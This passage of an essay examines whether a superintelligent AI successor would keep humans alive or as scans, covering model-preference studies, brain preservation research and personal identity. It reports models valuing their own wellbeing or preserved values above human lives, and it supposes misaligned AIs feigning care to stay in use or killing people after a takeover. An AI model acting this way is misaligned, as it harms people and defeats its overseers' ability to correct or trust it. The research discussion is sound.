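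The argument applies only once the AIs are mature. Until then they might need human labour or fear human resistance, and the post places the main danger in that period. The argument is also hard to reconcile with most of the other reasons a successor might have to keep people. An AI that keeps them to study, to sell to aliens or to impress a hidden examiner has a use for them, as humans do for laboratory mice. One commenter on the post expects AIs to preserve humans for such reasons, including trade and a wish to show that they can be trusted. The post's reassurance therefore holds for a successor that keeps people purely out of goodwill, and weakens the more the successor expects to gain from them.

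Another commenter thought the human record gave little reason for hope, citing indigenous peoples and the species that nobody cared enough about to save. A third replied that people spend something on endangered species and historic objects, and that a similar fraction of the AIs' resources could preserve humanity. The second commenter agreed but said that "we don't get to choose what existence means". Jeff Bezos raised Apollo rocket engines from the seabed and gave them to the Smithsonian Institution, and humans might likewise get storage space for their brain scans.

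A commenter defending the post concedes that a stingy superintelligence could use even fewer resources by skipping the scans and restarting humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. AIs would pretend to be humans to give the first generation a society. This would kill everyone now alive while preserving what the post calls the future of humanity, much as the Frozen Zoo might preserve the northern white rhino.

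### Ishi

The Smithsonian once kept the brain of Ishi, a Yahi man who had not wanted anyone to study it. In August 1911, starving and about fifty years old, he walked into Oroville, a town in northern California. Bower recounts in *Ishi's Long Road Home* that white vigilantes and bounty hunters had killed most of the 400 or so Yahi, and that he had spent four decades hiding with the last few. The sheriff handed him over to an anthropologist, who took him to live in the University of California's museum in San Francisco. He never told anyone his name, so people called him Ishi, which means "man" in the Yana language. In his first six months at the museum, 24,000 visitors came to watch him make arrows and light fires. He also worked with a linguist to document his language.

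Ishi died of tuberculosis in March 1916. He had said that he did not want his body used for scientific study, according to the California Indian Museum and Cultural Center's *Ishi* (2012). Alfred Kroeber, his friend and the head of the anthropology department, was away and wrote to forbid an autopsy, but the letter arrived after the doctors had removed the brain. That October Kroeber offered it to Aleš Hrdlička, a Smithsonian curator who was studying how brain size related to body weight and race. Hrdlička accepted it but never published a measurement of it or included it in a study.

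Ishi's keepers were fond of him, but they also valued him as a source of knowledge about his language and crafts, and after his death they valued his brain as a specimen. George Foster, a former student of Kroeber's, argued that Ishi had lived longer and in better health at the museum than he would have on a reservation, and that he probably didn't feel exploited. Nancy Rockafellar and Orin Starn, two scholars who searched for the brain, wrote that he was "an object to them as well as a friend". The anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Enduring legacy of a man apart*, thought Kroeber had given the brain away out of grief. If she is right, science was not his main reason. Whatever his motive, Kroeber did not follow Ishi's wishes, despite his affection for him.

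In 1997 four Maidu tribes from the area around Oroville began a campaign to bring Ishi's remains home. One Smithsonian official, who didn't know about the brain, told callers that it had never been there. The museum's repatriation staff knew where it was but had left it off a list they sent to the Californian tribes in 1998. In January 1999, after Starn found Kroeber's letters, they confirmed that they had it. Synapse's *Ishi* (2014) reports that the Smithsonian then decided the Maidu delegation had no cultural affiliation with Ishi. The museum offered the brain to the Redding Rancheria and the Pit River Tribe, whose members include descendants of the Yana, the larger group that included the Yahi.

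The descendants wanted the museum to stop keeping Ishi and return him to his own people. They had not asked for better storage or for the research that Hrdlička never did. Their spokesman told the Los Angeles Times, in *Help Sought in Return of Ishi's Remains*, that Ishi should lie "in the shadow of the mountain" his people held sacred, and that healing was impossible otherwise. A Californian court released Ishi's ashes to the two tribes in April 2000, and that August they buried the ashes with his brain in Deer Creek Canyon.

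The Smithsonian kept Ishi's brain for about 83 years, although for decades hardly anyone took an interest in it. A successor could leave a snapshot in storage in the same way, though this is a single human case and a competent AI would not lose track of what was in its own stores. The tribes got his remains back because he had living relatives and the law required the Smithsonian to look for them. People kept by a successor might have no relatives outside its control and no law above it to appeal to.

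### Retired AI models

Humans have also begun to archive AI models, which may be minds. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to preserve its old models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes the promise, which covers every model that Anthropic releases publicly or deploys for significant internal use and lasts at least as long as the company exists.

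Anthropic promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record its preferences. In a trial run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its own retirement. It asked the company to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users who had grown attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page.

Like a snapshot of a brain, a stored model does nothing unless somebody runs it, although a copy of its weights is exact and a brain scan would not be. Anthropic retires models because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number, while storing them costs very little. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company's promise to preserve weights as going beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, but thought it should do much more, especially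 to let people keep using the old models. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post wanted Anthropic to restart old models from time to time. Another expected this to cost nearly as much as running them permanently, but the first disagreed, arguing that most of the expense comes from serving millions of users.

Anthropic has since given one model more generous terms. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, and describes it in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* as the first model to go through the full retirement process. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, a software vendor, paying users can still talk to the model, researchers and developers can request access, and its retirement includes at least three months of weekly essays.

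Anthropic's stated reasons for its policy of storing retired models concern its users, research, safety and the models' possible welfare. It doesn't present the policy as an example for AIs to follow. Someone could still argue that future AIs will learn from it how to treat the minds they replace, but those AIs could also learn from everything else people do to AI models, including retraining them to want different things. If a successor copied the policy exactly, most people would be interviewed and then stored indefinitely, while a few favourites went on living. The storage would be guaranteed only while the institution that promised it still existed.

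### Asking models what a life is worth

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) was the first large attempt to measure how AI models value people. The researchers tested 23 language models, including GPT-4o, on 500 short descriptions of outcomes. They gave each model two outcomes at a time, such as receiving a kayak and a fall in global poverty, and asked it to answer "A" or "B" to show which it preferred. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders.

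They then fitted a utility to each outcome, treating it as a random draw from a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the gap between the means into a probability. Equal means give 50 percent, and a gap as large as the combined spread gives 84 percent. If a single set of utilities predicts most of a model's choices, the choices are coherent. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more coherent. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

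Researchers compared how models value different lives by varying the number of people saved, *N*, and fitting a utility curve, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, for each group. The curves showed how many people from one country had the same utility as one person from another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives equalled one atheist life. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. The same model may deny that it prefers one country's people to another's when asked directly.

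These ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them because the utility curve is logarithmic. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e* raised to the power of their difference in *b* divided by *a*. When *a* is 0.5, a difference of 1.15 produces a rate of ten to one, on a scale where utilities run from about −3 to 3. On a flatter curve, an even smaller difference would produce the same rate.

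#### Wording and setting

Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held up under translation into other languages, typing errors, rephrased questions and long stretches of unrelated computer code. A model with no preference between two options often picks "A" every time, so they averaged its answers over both orders, which turns this habit into an even split.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether the forced choice itself produced the ranking of nationalities. When models could rate the lives equally on a five-point scale, the scores were fairly uniform across countries. When the researchers removed the neutral midpoint, a hierarchy appeared. Averaging over both orders of the options doesn't solve this, because a model might use nationality as a tie-breaker. It would then choose the Japanese person in either order, and the fitted utilities would show a strong preference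 even though the model would have rated the two lives equally if given that option.

Forced-choice tests can also make models that agree appear to differ. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examined an earlier finding that OpenAI's reasoning models were more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person to save several. The original prompt asked for advice ("Should I pull the lever?") and named the well-known trolley dilemma instead of describing it. With a reworded prompt, GPT-4o chose the sacrifice 99 to 100 percent of the time, like the reasoning models.

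Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) present the most extensive challenge in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They gave five models choices among 50 outcomes, either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from any two settings. But 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings, and the rankings of outcomes within the human life and self-preservation categories were among the least stable. The highest exchange rate across the settings was 2.47 times the lowest for the median pair of outcomes, and more than 22 times the lowest for one pair in ten.

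In the school essay, for six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings. The model would therefore seem to put its own values before most human lives if tested only with the school essay, and to do the opposite if asked the bare question.

The original figures may be accurate for GPT-4o and that question, because a shift of 2.47 would not erase a tenfold bias and Trhlik and colleagues did not test that model. Their results do undermine the idea that a model has one exchange rate. They do not show whether the setting changes the models' preferences or only their predictions of what the user expects to read.

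#### Whether the preferences affect behaviour

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they reliably say they prefer, such as saving one group rather than another. They first measured seven models' preferences over lives saved and public policies, and could use these measurements to predict 94 percent of the choices held back for testing. They then asked each model to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition, and told it what outcome a sponsor would fund if it won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome had been offered.

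Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize. Urging the models to try hard raised the win rate to 76.8 percent, so they were capable of better work. Offering to fund something harmful made their work worse, with a win rate of 40.5 percent, which suggests that disbelief in the sponsor doesn't explain why preferred outcomes had no effect. Developers deliberately train models to avoid causing harm, so a trained aversion affected the work while incidental preferences did not.

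Preferences may matter more when the task is a judgement. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers with their play in games. Its predictions, based only on the answers, covered the final round, where a player has no future moves to plan for. They were most consistently wrong about how much money the models themselves ended up with.

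Researchers are also designing tests that rely less on what a model says about itself. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes asking models to choose between equally competent humans and AIs, and showing them unlabelled texts by both. If a model prefers the AI's text only when it recognises the source, it is favouring AIs, but if it prefers that text even without recognising the source, it may just like the style.

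### From present models to a superintelligence

The case for extrapolating from these tests rests on trends. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences and that those preferences were more alike, a similarity they suspect comes from training on overlapping data. If these trends continued, a superintelligence might have a more consistent version of the values present models express. But among the five models in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answers most when the setting changed, and the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, changed its answers least. This casts doubt on the trend toward consistency, although five models are too few to establish the opposite trend.

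A superintelligence would also have gone through much training that no present model has had, perhaps designed by other AIs. It would know what its developers hoped to hear. A kind AI and a misaligned one that wanted to stay in use would both say they valued human lives, so developers could not tell them apart by asking.

Whether a successor would keep people depends on how much it values any human life relative to an enormous gain in resources, and on how that changes as the gain grows. The tests don't measure this either. An AI that valued American lives at a tenth of Japanese lives could still easily spare both if doing so only meant a month's delay. Suppose an AI valued its own resources on a logarithmic curve like the ones fitted to GPT-4o's answers about lives. Giving up a small share *c* would lower its utility by about *a* × *c*, however many galaxies it had. It would then behave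 like Greenblatt's AI, which sets aside a fixed share for humans. But the fitted curves describe answers about lives and years of wellbeing, and nobody knows whether they would hold for an AI's own resources or on the scale of galaxies. Nor did any of these researchers ask a model to choose between letting a person live and keeping a scan, which is the choice people in a successor's care would most want to know about.

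## Experiments on recording and restoring a person

Nobody has yet made a scan that contains a person, which a successor would need if it preferred keeping scans of people to keeping people alive. What such a scan would have to include depends on how the brain stores long-term memories and character, which neuroscientists understand only in outline. Some laboratories are trying to preserve whole brains well enough to be scanned later. Others build models of particular people from what those people say rather than from their brains.

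### Where the brain keeps its memories

If memories depended on continuous electrical activity, a snapshot of the brain would lose them. Surgeons regularly come close to testing this with deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, in which they cool a patient until the heart and the brain's electrical activity stop, operate, and then warm the patient up. Patients usually wake with their long-term memories and personality intact. *Structural brain preservation* (2024) also describes avalanche survivors whose hearts stopped from cold and who kept their memories. Short-term memory probably does depend on electrical activity, so a revived person might not remember their last few minutes.

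Experiments with drugs also suggest that old memories are lasting physical changes. Drugs that stop cells making new proteins disrupt a memory if an animal receives them during training or soon afterwards, but giving them six or more days later has no effect on recall. The leading candidate for the lasting change is the pattern of connections between neurons and the strength of each synapse. In 2012 researchers tagged some of the neurons involved in an animal's memory and made the animal recall it by stimulating those neurons with light. Later experimenters erased memories and created false ones.

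These experiments identify cells that matter to a memory but don't show which property of the cells holds it. That property could be the number of receptors at each synapse, the ion channels that make a neuron easier to excite, or several such features at once. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) compare this with genetics. Biologists know that three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein, but nobody knows the equivalent for memory.

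Many synapses sit on tiny spines that stick out from a neuron's branches. In mature hippocampal neurons, these spines disappear at low temperatures and grow back in the same places on warming. Since patients' memories survive deep cooling, the spines present at a given moment may not be the whole record of a memory. Something else must mark where the spines belong, and a scan of a cold brain would need to capture that too. A wiring map might therefore show how neurons connect but leave out properties of the neurons and synapses that affect how they work.

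### Preserving a brain

Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation is the most detailed preservation method. A technician pumps aldehydes through the blood vessels, which kills the tissue and locks its proteins in place almost at once. The technician can then add antifreeze slowly, so that the brain doesn't shrivel, and cool it until it turns to glass without forming ice. The brain can't simply be warmed up and restarted, so revival would mean reading it and rebuilding the person from what it contained.

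The inventor of the technique later founded Nectome, an American company that sells brain preservation, and describes the evidence in the forum post *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund*. A neuroscientist from the Brain Preservation Foundation, which was offering a prize, watched the preservation of a rabbit and a pig and sealed the samples against tampering. He then imaged randomly chosen pieces at a resolution of 8 to 16 nanometres, fine enough to follow individual neurons to their synapses. The judges awarded the prize based on these samples, because no one had the means to image the whole brain.

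This version requires the pumps to take over while the heart is still beating, which the law does not allow in humans. Nectome's newer procedure begins after a terminally ill client has taken assisted-dying drugs and a doctor has declared death. The company concluded from experiments on rats that it has about twelve minutes to start the pumps if the client has already received a blood thinner. The surgery took four and a half minutes on a pig, and the resulting images looked traceable. The pig study was still an unreviewed preprint when Future Timeline (2026) reported it.

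The results in humans are much worse. The brain that Nectome's founder considers the best preserved in the world belonged to a 46-year-old man with motor neurone disease, and the pumps started about 90 minutes after his death. Some regions received no preservative, others were badly swollen, and the foundation's neuroscientist judged the images untraceable. *Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain* (2026) explains how delay causes this damage. Blockages form inside the blood vessels, cells around the vessels swell, and the vessel walls contract and then break down, so the preservative reaches some areas and misses others.

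In the race ending of *AI 2027*, robots scan the brains of billions of people killed by a biological weapon. If the twelve-minute window is roughly right and applies to human brains, the robots would have to reach nearly everyone within minutes of death, or the AI would have to work out the original structure from damaged tissue. The AI might partly succeed, because damage can leave clues to that structure. But if it wanted good scans, it would do much better to preserve people in an orderly way than to scan them after a mass killing.

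#### Keeping the tissue alive

A rival approach leaves out the aldehydes and tries to revive the tissue. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) used slices of mouse brain a third of a millimetre thick that included the hippocampus, a region needed to form memories. They soaked the slices in antifreeze, cooled them to −196 °C, kept them cold for up to a week, and rewarmed them at about 80 degrees a second. The neurons fired again and passed signals to one another. Their synapses could still undergo long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening that many neuroscientists consider a basis of learning.

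Whole brains were harder to preserve. In early attempts, antifreeze pumped in through the blood vessels drew out so much water that the brains shrank to less than half their normal weight and never responded again. German and colleagues then alternated the antifreeze with a solution that put some of the water back, and stored the brains in the skull at −140 °C for up to eight days. One attempt in three produced tissue good enough to test. They tested only slices of the hippocampus, which deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours anyway, and did not revive any mice. They warn against assuming that the method will work on large organs, because heat cannot enter or leave a bigger brain fast enough.

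The experiment also leaves open whether old memories survived, because long-term potentiation after rewarming shows only that synapses can still change. The relevant test is to train an animal, preserve it, revive it and see what it remembers. Researchers have done this with the worm *C. elegans*, which retained learned behaviours. But *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, one of whose authors ran the worm experiment, acknowledges that nobody has independently replicated the result and that the worm has about 300 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human.

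Experiments on human tissue have given mixed results. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* reports nearly normal activity in rewarmed organoids, which are small clumps of brain-like tissue grown in a dish and have no memories. A 2026 preprint discussed in *Honey, I shrunk the brain* covers conditions closer to those of ordinary cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. The donor, a 73-year-old cancer patient, had been short of oxygen for two days before he died, and the antifreeze went in three hours after his death. After four years in storage, samples of his cortex were severely shrunken but still had recognisable synapses. A wiring map would also require following the branches from each synapse back to the two neurons it joins, which is much harder than recognising the synapse.

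### Reading the wiring and running it

Biologists mapped the nervous system of the worm C. elegans in 1986. Although the worm has few neurons, the median respondent in a 2024 survey of neuroscientists by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues expected the first emulation of one in about 2045. The map shows which neurons connect, but it shows little about how strongly each one affects the next or how experience has altered the connection.

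The largest complete brain map published by the end of 2024 was of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Researchers turned it into a working model by giving every neuron the same simple rule for when to fire and estimating from the images whether it excited or inhibited its neighbours. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, as it would in a hungry fly. Wiring alone can therefore reproduce part of an instinct, but this is weaker evidence about preserving a person, because all flies share this instinct and the model contained nothing that one particular fly had learned. The model also lacked hormones, most of the differences between types of neuron, and any way for its synapses to change.

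Wiring maps of mammalian brains still cover only fragments. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, roughly a five-hundredth of the mouse's brain and less than a millionth of the volume of a human brain. The fragment contained some 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The researchers had first recorded about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare what a neuron did with what it was connected to. Such matched data could eventually let researchers infer a neuron's behaviour from its appearance, which would be essential for reviving a person whose brain nobody had recorded in life.

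### What neuroscientists and doctors expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues received survey answers from 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 were identified from the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference. Respondents estimated the probability that an animal's brain, if successfully preserved with aldehydes and cold, "would retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median estimate was 41 percent.

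This figure, which people usually round to 40, describes few of the respondents well because their answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. The question also covered only "some" memories. Recovering a single memory from a brain, such as the route through one maze, would satisfy it, but restoring only one memory would hardly count as reviving a person.

In a separate question, respondents estimated the chance of meeting a higher standard, an emulation that accurately reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate was 40 percent with recordings only from other members of the species, and 62 percent with recordings from the animal's own brain cells as well. If the respondents are right, a successor that plans ahead has a reason to study people while they are alive, and cannot rely entirely on preserved brains. The median respondent gave even odds of the first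 human emulation by about 2125.

On theory, 70.5 percent of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and their strengths, but only 45.6 percent agreed that anyone could in principle read even one memory from a static snapshot of a brain, including its molecules. Nearly half thought a reader would also need measurements of changing activity. These views are compatible, because a connection might store a memory in a form that can be interpreted only when the network is running. Some respondents called their own answers "wild speculation". The memory specialists were less optimistic than the others about decoding, with a median estimate of 30 percent against 50, but there were so few specialists that the difference could easily be due to chance.

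Doctors were more sceptical. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) surveyed 334 American physicians in October 2025. They described a patient preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest, whose scans and biopsies showed the brain intact down to its synapses and key molecules. The doctors estimated the probability that enough information about memory and personality remained for it to be "technologically possible to revive this patient", however far in the future. Their median answer was 25.5 percent. When asked more loosely about revival, 27.9 percent called it plausible and 47 percent implausible.

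The 25 percent figure applies only to a brain preserved almost perfectly, and no human brain in the cases above meets that standard. It is therefore not a patient's chance of waking up, though it is sometimes read that way. That chance would also depend on whether the storage lasts, whether anybody invents a way to revive people, and whether whoever then holds power wants to use it. The earlier arguments about motive apply equally to a preservation company's customers and to people scanned by a machine.

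Both surveys have weaknesses. Only 7 percent of the conference group replied, though the invitation mentioned only a survey on the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited how many people answered out of enthusiasm for preservation. Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons Are Weirdly Optimistic About Cryonics for Life Extension* notes that the doctors' survey has three authors, all of whom work in cryonics. Neither group had revived anyone or decoded a memory from a preserved brain, so the surveys measure informed opinion on a question that nobody has been able to test.

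### Preservation as an alternative to rushing AI

In August 2026 supporters of preservation made the political argument that it would weaken the case for rushing to build superintelligence. About 170,000 people die each day, and some people want superintelligence soon because it might cure ageing and disease. If the dying could be preserved until those cures existed, a slower and safer pace would no longer deny them the cures.

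Nick Bostrom's simplest calculation of when to build superintelligence, from February 2026, shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that people have 40 years left without it and 1,400 if it goes well, and that everyone dies at once if it goes badly. Someone who cares only about their expected lifespan should accept any risk of annihilation below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. (Bostrom was exploring the argument and did not recommend this as a policy.) Now let preservation offer a chance *q* of the same 1,400 years to those who wait. Waiting is then worth 40 + 1,400*q* years, and the highest acceptable risk falls to

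1 − (40 + 1,400*q*)/1,400.

If *q* is 25 percent, which is generous, the limit is about 72 percent. If *q* is 5 percent, the limit is 92 percent. Preservation makes this person more cautious, but they would still take a gamble that most people would find appalling, because they still count only their own years.

The argument is more persuasive to people who feel torn and would gladly wait if waiting didn't mean abandoning their parents. To persuade them, preservation would have to be available to a large share of the dying. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues estimate that several hundred people have been preserved worldwide, while over 60 million die each year. A procedure that must begin within twelve minutes of a planned death cannot help someone who collapses at home. Preservation may also do little to slow companies racing for money or power.

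### Predicting people from interviews

Most people will leave no preserved brain, but many will leave a great deal of text, which a language model can use to imitate them. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Joon Sung Park and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of imitation. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer questions as that person would. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about attitudes and behaviour, the models matched about 69 percent of people's answers. When the same people took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated about 81 percent of their answers. The paper's headline result, that the models were 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves, is the first figure divided by the second.

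Much of that score does not reflect anything particular to the individual. Models given only facts such as age, sex, race and politics reached about 71 percent on the same scale, so the two-hour interview added about 14 points. The interview-based models also did worse at predicting how people would split or entrust money in economic games.

Later tests of these models, which researchers call digital twins, gave less favourable results. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University built twins from people's answers to hundreds of questions, then compared them with the same people in 19 new studies in 2025. The twins were about 75 percent accurate, no better than generic characters built from demographic facts. The correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only about 0.2. The twins did worse on political questions and for people with less education, lower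 incomes or views far from the centre.

A twin can have high accuracy and low correlation. On a scale from 1 to 5, with partial credit for near misses, a twin that always answers 3 scores 75 percent if people's answers are one point away on average. Its answers reflect what people are like in general but not how this person differs from others, which is what matters to somebody who hopes to be recreated. The detailed personal data did raise the correlation, so the twins captured something individual, though not much.

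#### Predicting answers and storing the person

Even a perfect score on such tests would not establish that the twin contained the person. In their questions to neuroscientists, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave the memory of a password as an example of something a brain might hold. If a woman never told anyone her password, her twin could predict her votes, jokes and choice of restaurant for years and still be unable to produce it. A good enough snapshot of her brain would include the password, along with her private grief and the layout of her childhood bedroom. A preserved brain may contain all of this, but nobody can currently retrieve any of it.

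A two-hour interview might yield 6,500 words from the person, or about 40 kilobytes. A usable record of a brain, at the 10¹⁵ bytes assumed earlier, would be about 25 billion times larger. Much of that information may be irrelevant to who the person is, and a language model already contains a great deal of information about people in general, so the transcript needs to supply only what is distinctive. But it can supply only what came up in the interview. Twins, which need neither brains nor anyone's cooperation, might satisfy a successor that wanted to know how humans respond to things, but they should not satisfy one that wanted to keep particular people.

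In *Writing for the AIs* (2025), Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, considers whether people should write partly so that future AIs can recreate them. He is doubtful, even though he has published far more than most people, because he thinks different writers can share a style and a set of opinions. Even a superintelligence might not be able to tell from the text which of them it had recreated.

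### Simulating the past to recover the dead

Alexey Turchin proposes simulating everyone to make up for missing information. In *You Only Live Twice* he describes a future AI that gathers every surviving trace of the past, including DNA from graves, furniture and soil. As in *Resurrection through simulation*, the AI runs history forward and forces it to fit the records, so Homer has to write the *Iliad*. It records each person's mind at the moment of death and later wakes them in a simulated afterlife, where it gradually explains what has happened. Moravec's archaeologists would reconstruct the dead from much the same evidence, but Turchin argues for simulating everyone together because a single life involves hundreds or thousands of other people, and one piece of evidence can constrain them all. For example, if a town had a tower, everyone who lived there knew about it.

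The method recovers shared facts well but private ones badly. Turchin's example is the Russian tsar Alexander I, who may have joined the plot to kill his father. A simulated Alexander would go on to do everything in the history books whether he remembered plotting or being innocent. Each unrecorded yes-or-no fact like this doubles the number of pasts that fit the evidence, so 1,000 independent facts would allow about 10³⁰¹ pasts.

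The errors also compound. If a simulated couple in 1850 quarrel on an evening when the real couple made up, a different child may be born. That child may grow up to marry a man who in reality married another woman, leaving that woman's real children without a father. DNA can correct some of these errors because it establishes who was born, but it cannot recover conversations, and the AI can correct the simulation only where a record survives. Elsewhere, simulated people form memories of things that never happened and teach their children accordingly. Turchin expects uncertainty to grow exponentially with distance into the past. People who left almost no trace would appear as background characters without minds, or the AI would make them up at random. For most people who died before modern record-keeping, then, what he calls resurrection would create a different person.

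Turchin proposes that an AI fill the gaps in what is known of a dead person's mind with quantum random numbers. If the many-worlds interpretation is correct, every version consistent with the evidence would then wake up in some branch, including the right one. Generating a whole mind at random would mostly produce garbage or damaged people. Another writer, whom Turchin quotes, objected that even well-formed random minds would have memories that didn't match their personalities, and skills they had never practised. Turchin would therefore have the AI start from a general model of the human mind, keep everything the records establish, and randomise the events of a simulated life rather than the finished brain. Different branches would cooperate, each reviving people whom others had lost.

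He illustrates the problem with a man called Bob, who wants his dead friend John Smith back but remembers only that the surname began with S. Suppose a person is nothing more than a name, and Bob's generator picks the other four letters of the surname at random. It will produce Smith in one branch out of 456,976. In all the others, Bob gets a different John whose surname begins with S. John might have no complaint if he regards the copy in that one branch as himself. But Bob will almost certainly spend the rest of his life with the wrong man, and he won't be able to tell because he remembers only the first letter.

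## Thought experiments on whether a stored copy is the person

A successor with perfect snapshots would not have Bob's problem. Suppose it holds a snapshot of Anna, whose body is gone. If the successor runs it, somebody will answer to Anna's name and know the password she never told anyone, but we could not find out whether that somebody is Anna by building a better scanner.

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers asks separately whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. A person survives as an emulation only if the answer to both questions is yes.

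### Whether an emulation would be conscious

Some philosophers hold that only living tissue can have experiences. Functionalists hold that experience depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so a computer organised like a brain would have experiences too. Chalmers leans toward functionalism. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but nobody knows how a brain could be either, and he sees no difference in principle that would let brains be conscious but not silicon.

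In his main argument, Chalmers imagines replacing Anna's neurons one at a time with circuits that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour never changes, so she goes on saying that she is conscious. If her experience disappeared along the way, it would either vanish when a single neuron was replaced or fade gradually. It is very hard to believe that replacing one neuron could end it. If it faded, at some stage she would, for example, see only black and white while sincerely describing a colourful garden. Chalmers finds it implausible that a mind working normally could be so wrong about its own experience. He concludes that her experience would remain throughout, so a full emulation would be conscious.

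Some people are that wrong, such as patients with brain damage who are blind but insist that they can see. But these patients also walk into furniture, whereas Anna functions perfectly, so they are weak evidence against Chalmers. A more serious doubt is whether a circuit could copy everything a neuron does, as Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument. *Replication Ethics* (2017) adds that even an accurate emulation need not be conscious unless functionalism is true.

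If functionalism is false, running Anna's snapshot as software would produce a convincing imitation of her that wasn't conscious. The successor could still use the snapshot to build a living brain and body, so we would still have to ask whether the result was Anna.

### The teletransporter

In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a machine for travelling to Mars. A scanner on Earth destroys the traveller's brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. A radio signal carries the record to Mars, where another machine uses new matter to build a copy, which Parfit calls a Replica. The Replica remembers pressing the button and has the same shaving cut on his lip. Many readers see this as a fast way to travel.

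Several years later, the traveller tries a new scanner that leaves him standing in the cubicle but damages his heart, so that he will die within days. He talks by video to his Replica, who promises to look after the children and finish the book he is writing. In this version, which Parfit calls the Branch-Line Case, the man on Mars is plainly somebody else, since if you pinch one of them, the other feels nothing. Yet the machine built this Replica the same way it built the earlier ones. A snapshot is the same kind of record, stored instead of sent to Mars.

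#### Psychological continuity

One account makes identity depend on psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention or keeping a belief. On Parfit's version, a person today is strongly connected to someone yesterday if there are at least half as many connections between them as hold from one day to the next in nearly every actual person's life. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of these strong connections, so an old woman can be the same person as a girl whose days she has mostly forgotten.

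Continuity must also have the right kind of cause, and it must not branch into two people. Philosophers who accept only the normal cause, the survival of the brain, would say the traveller dies, while those who accept any reliable cause would say he reaches Mars, because the scanner is reliable.

#### Bodies and animals

Others think a person survives only if enough of the body or brain does. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit sets out the philosopher Bernard Williams's argument against the view that psychological continuity makes someone the same person. Two future people could both be psychologically continuous with Anna, but they could not both be Anna, since they would be different people from each other. So psychological continuity cannot be what makes someone Anna.

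Eric Olson argues in *To be human is to be animal* that each of us is a biological organism. If so, sending a description of a person to a computer no more moves the person there than sending a description of a dog moves the dog. In *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022), Olson questions whether any transfer of information could move a human being into a computer. He also asks whether the procedure might serve our interests just as well even if it couldn't move us.

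#### The closest continuer

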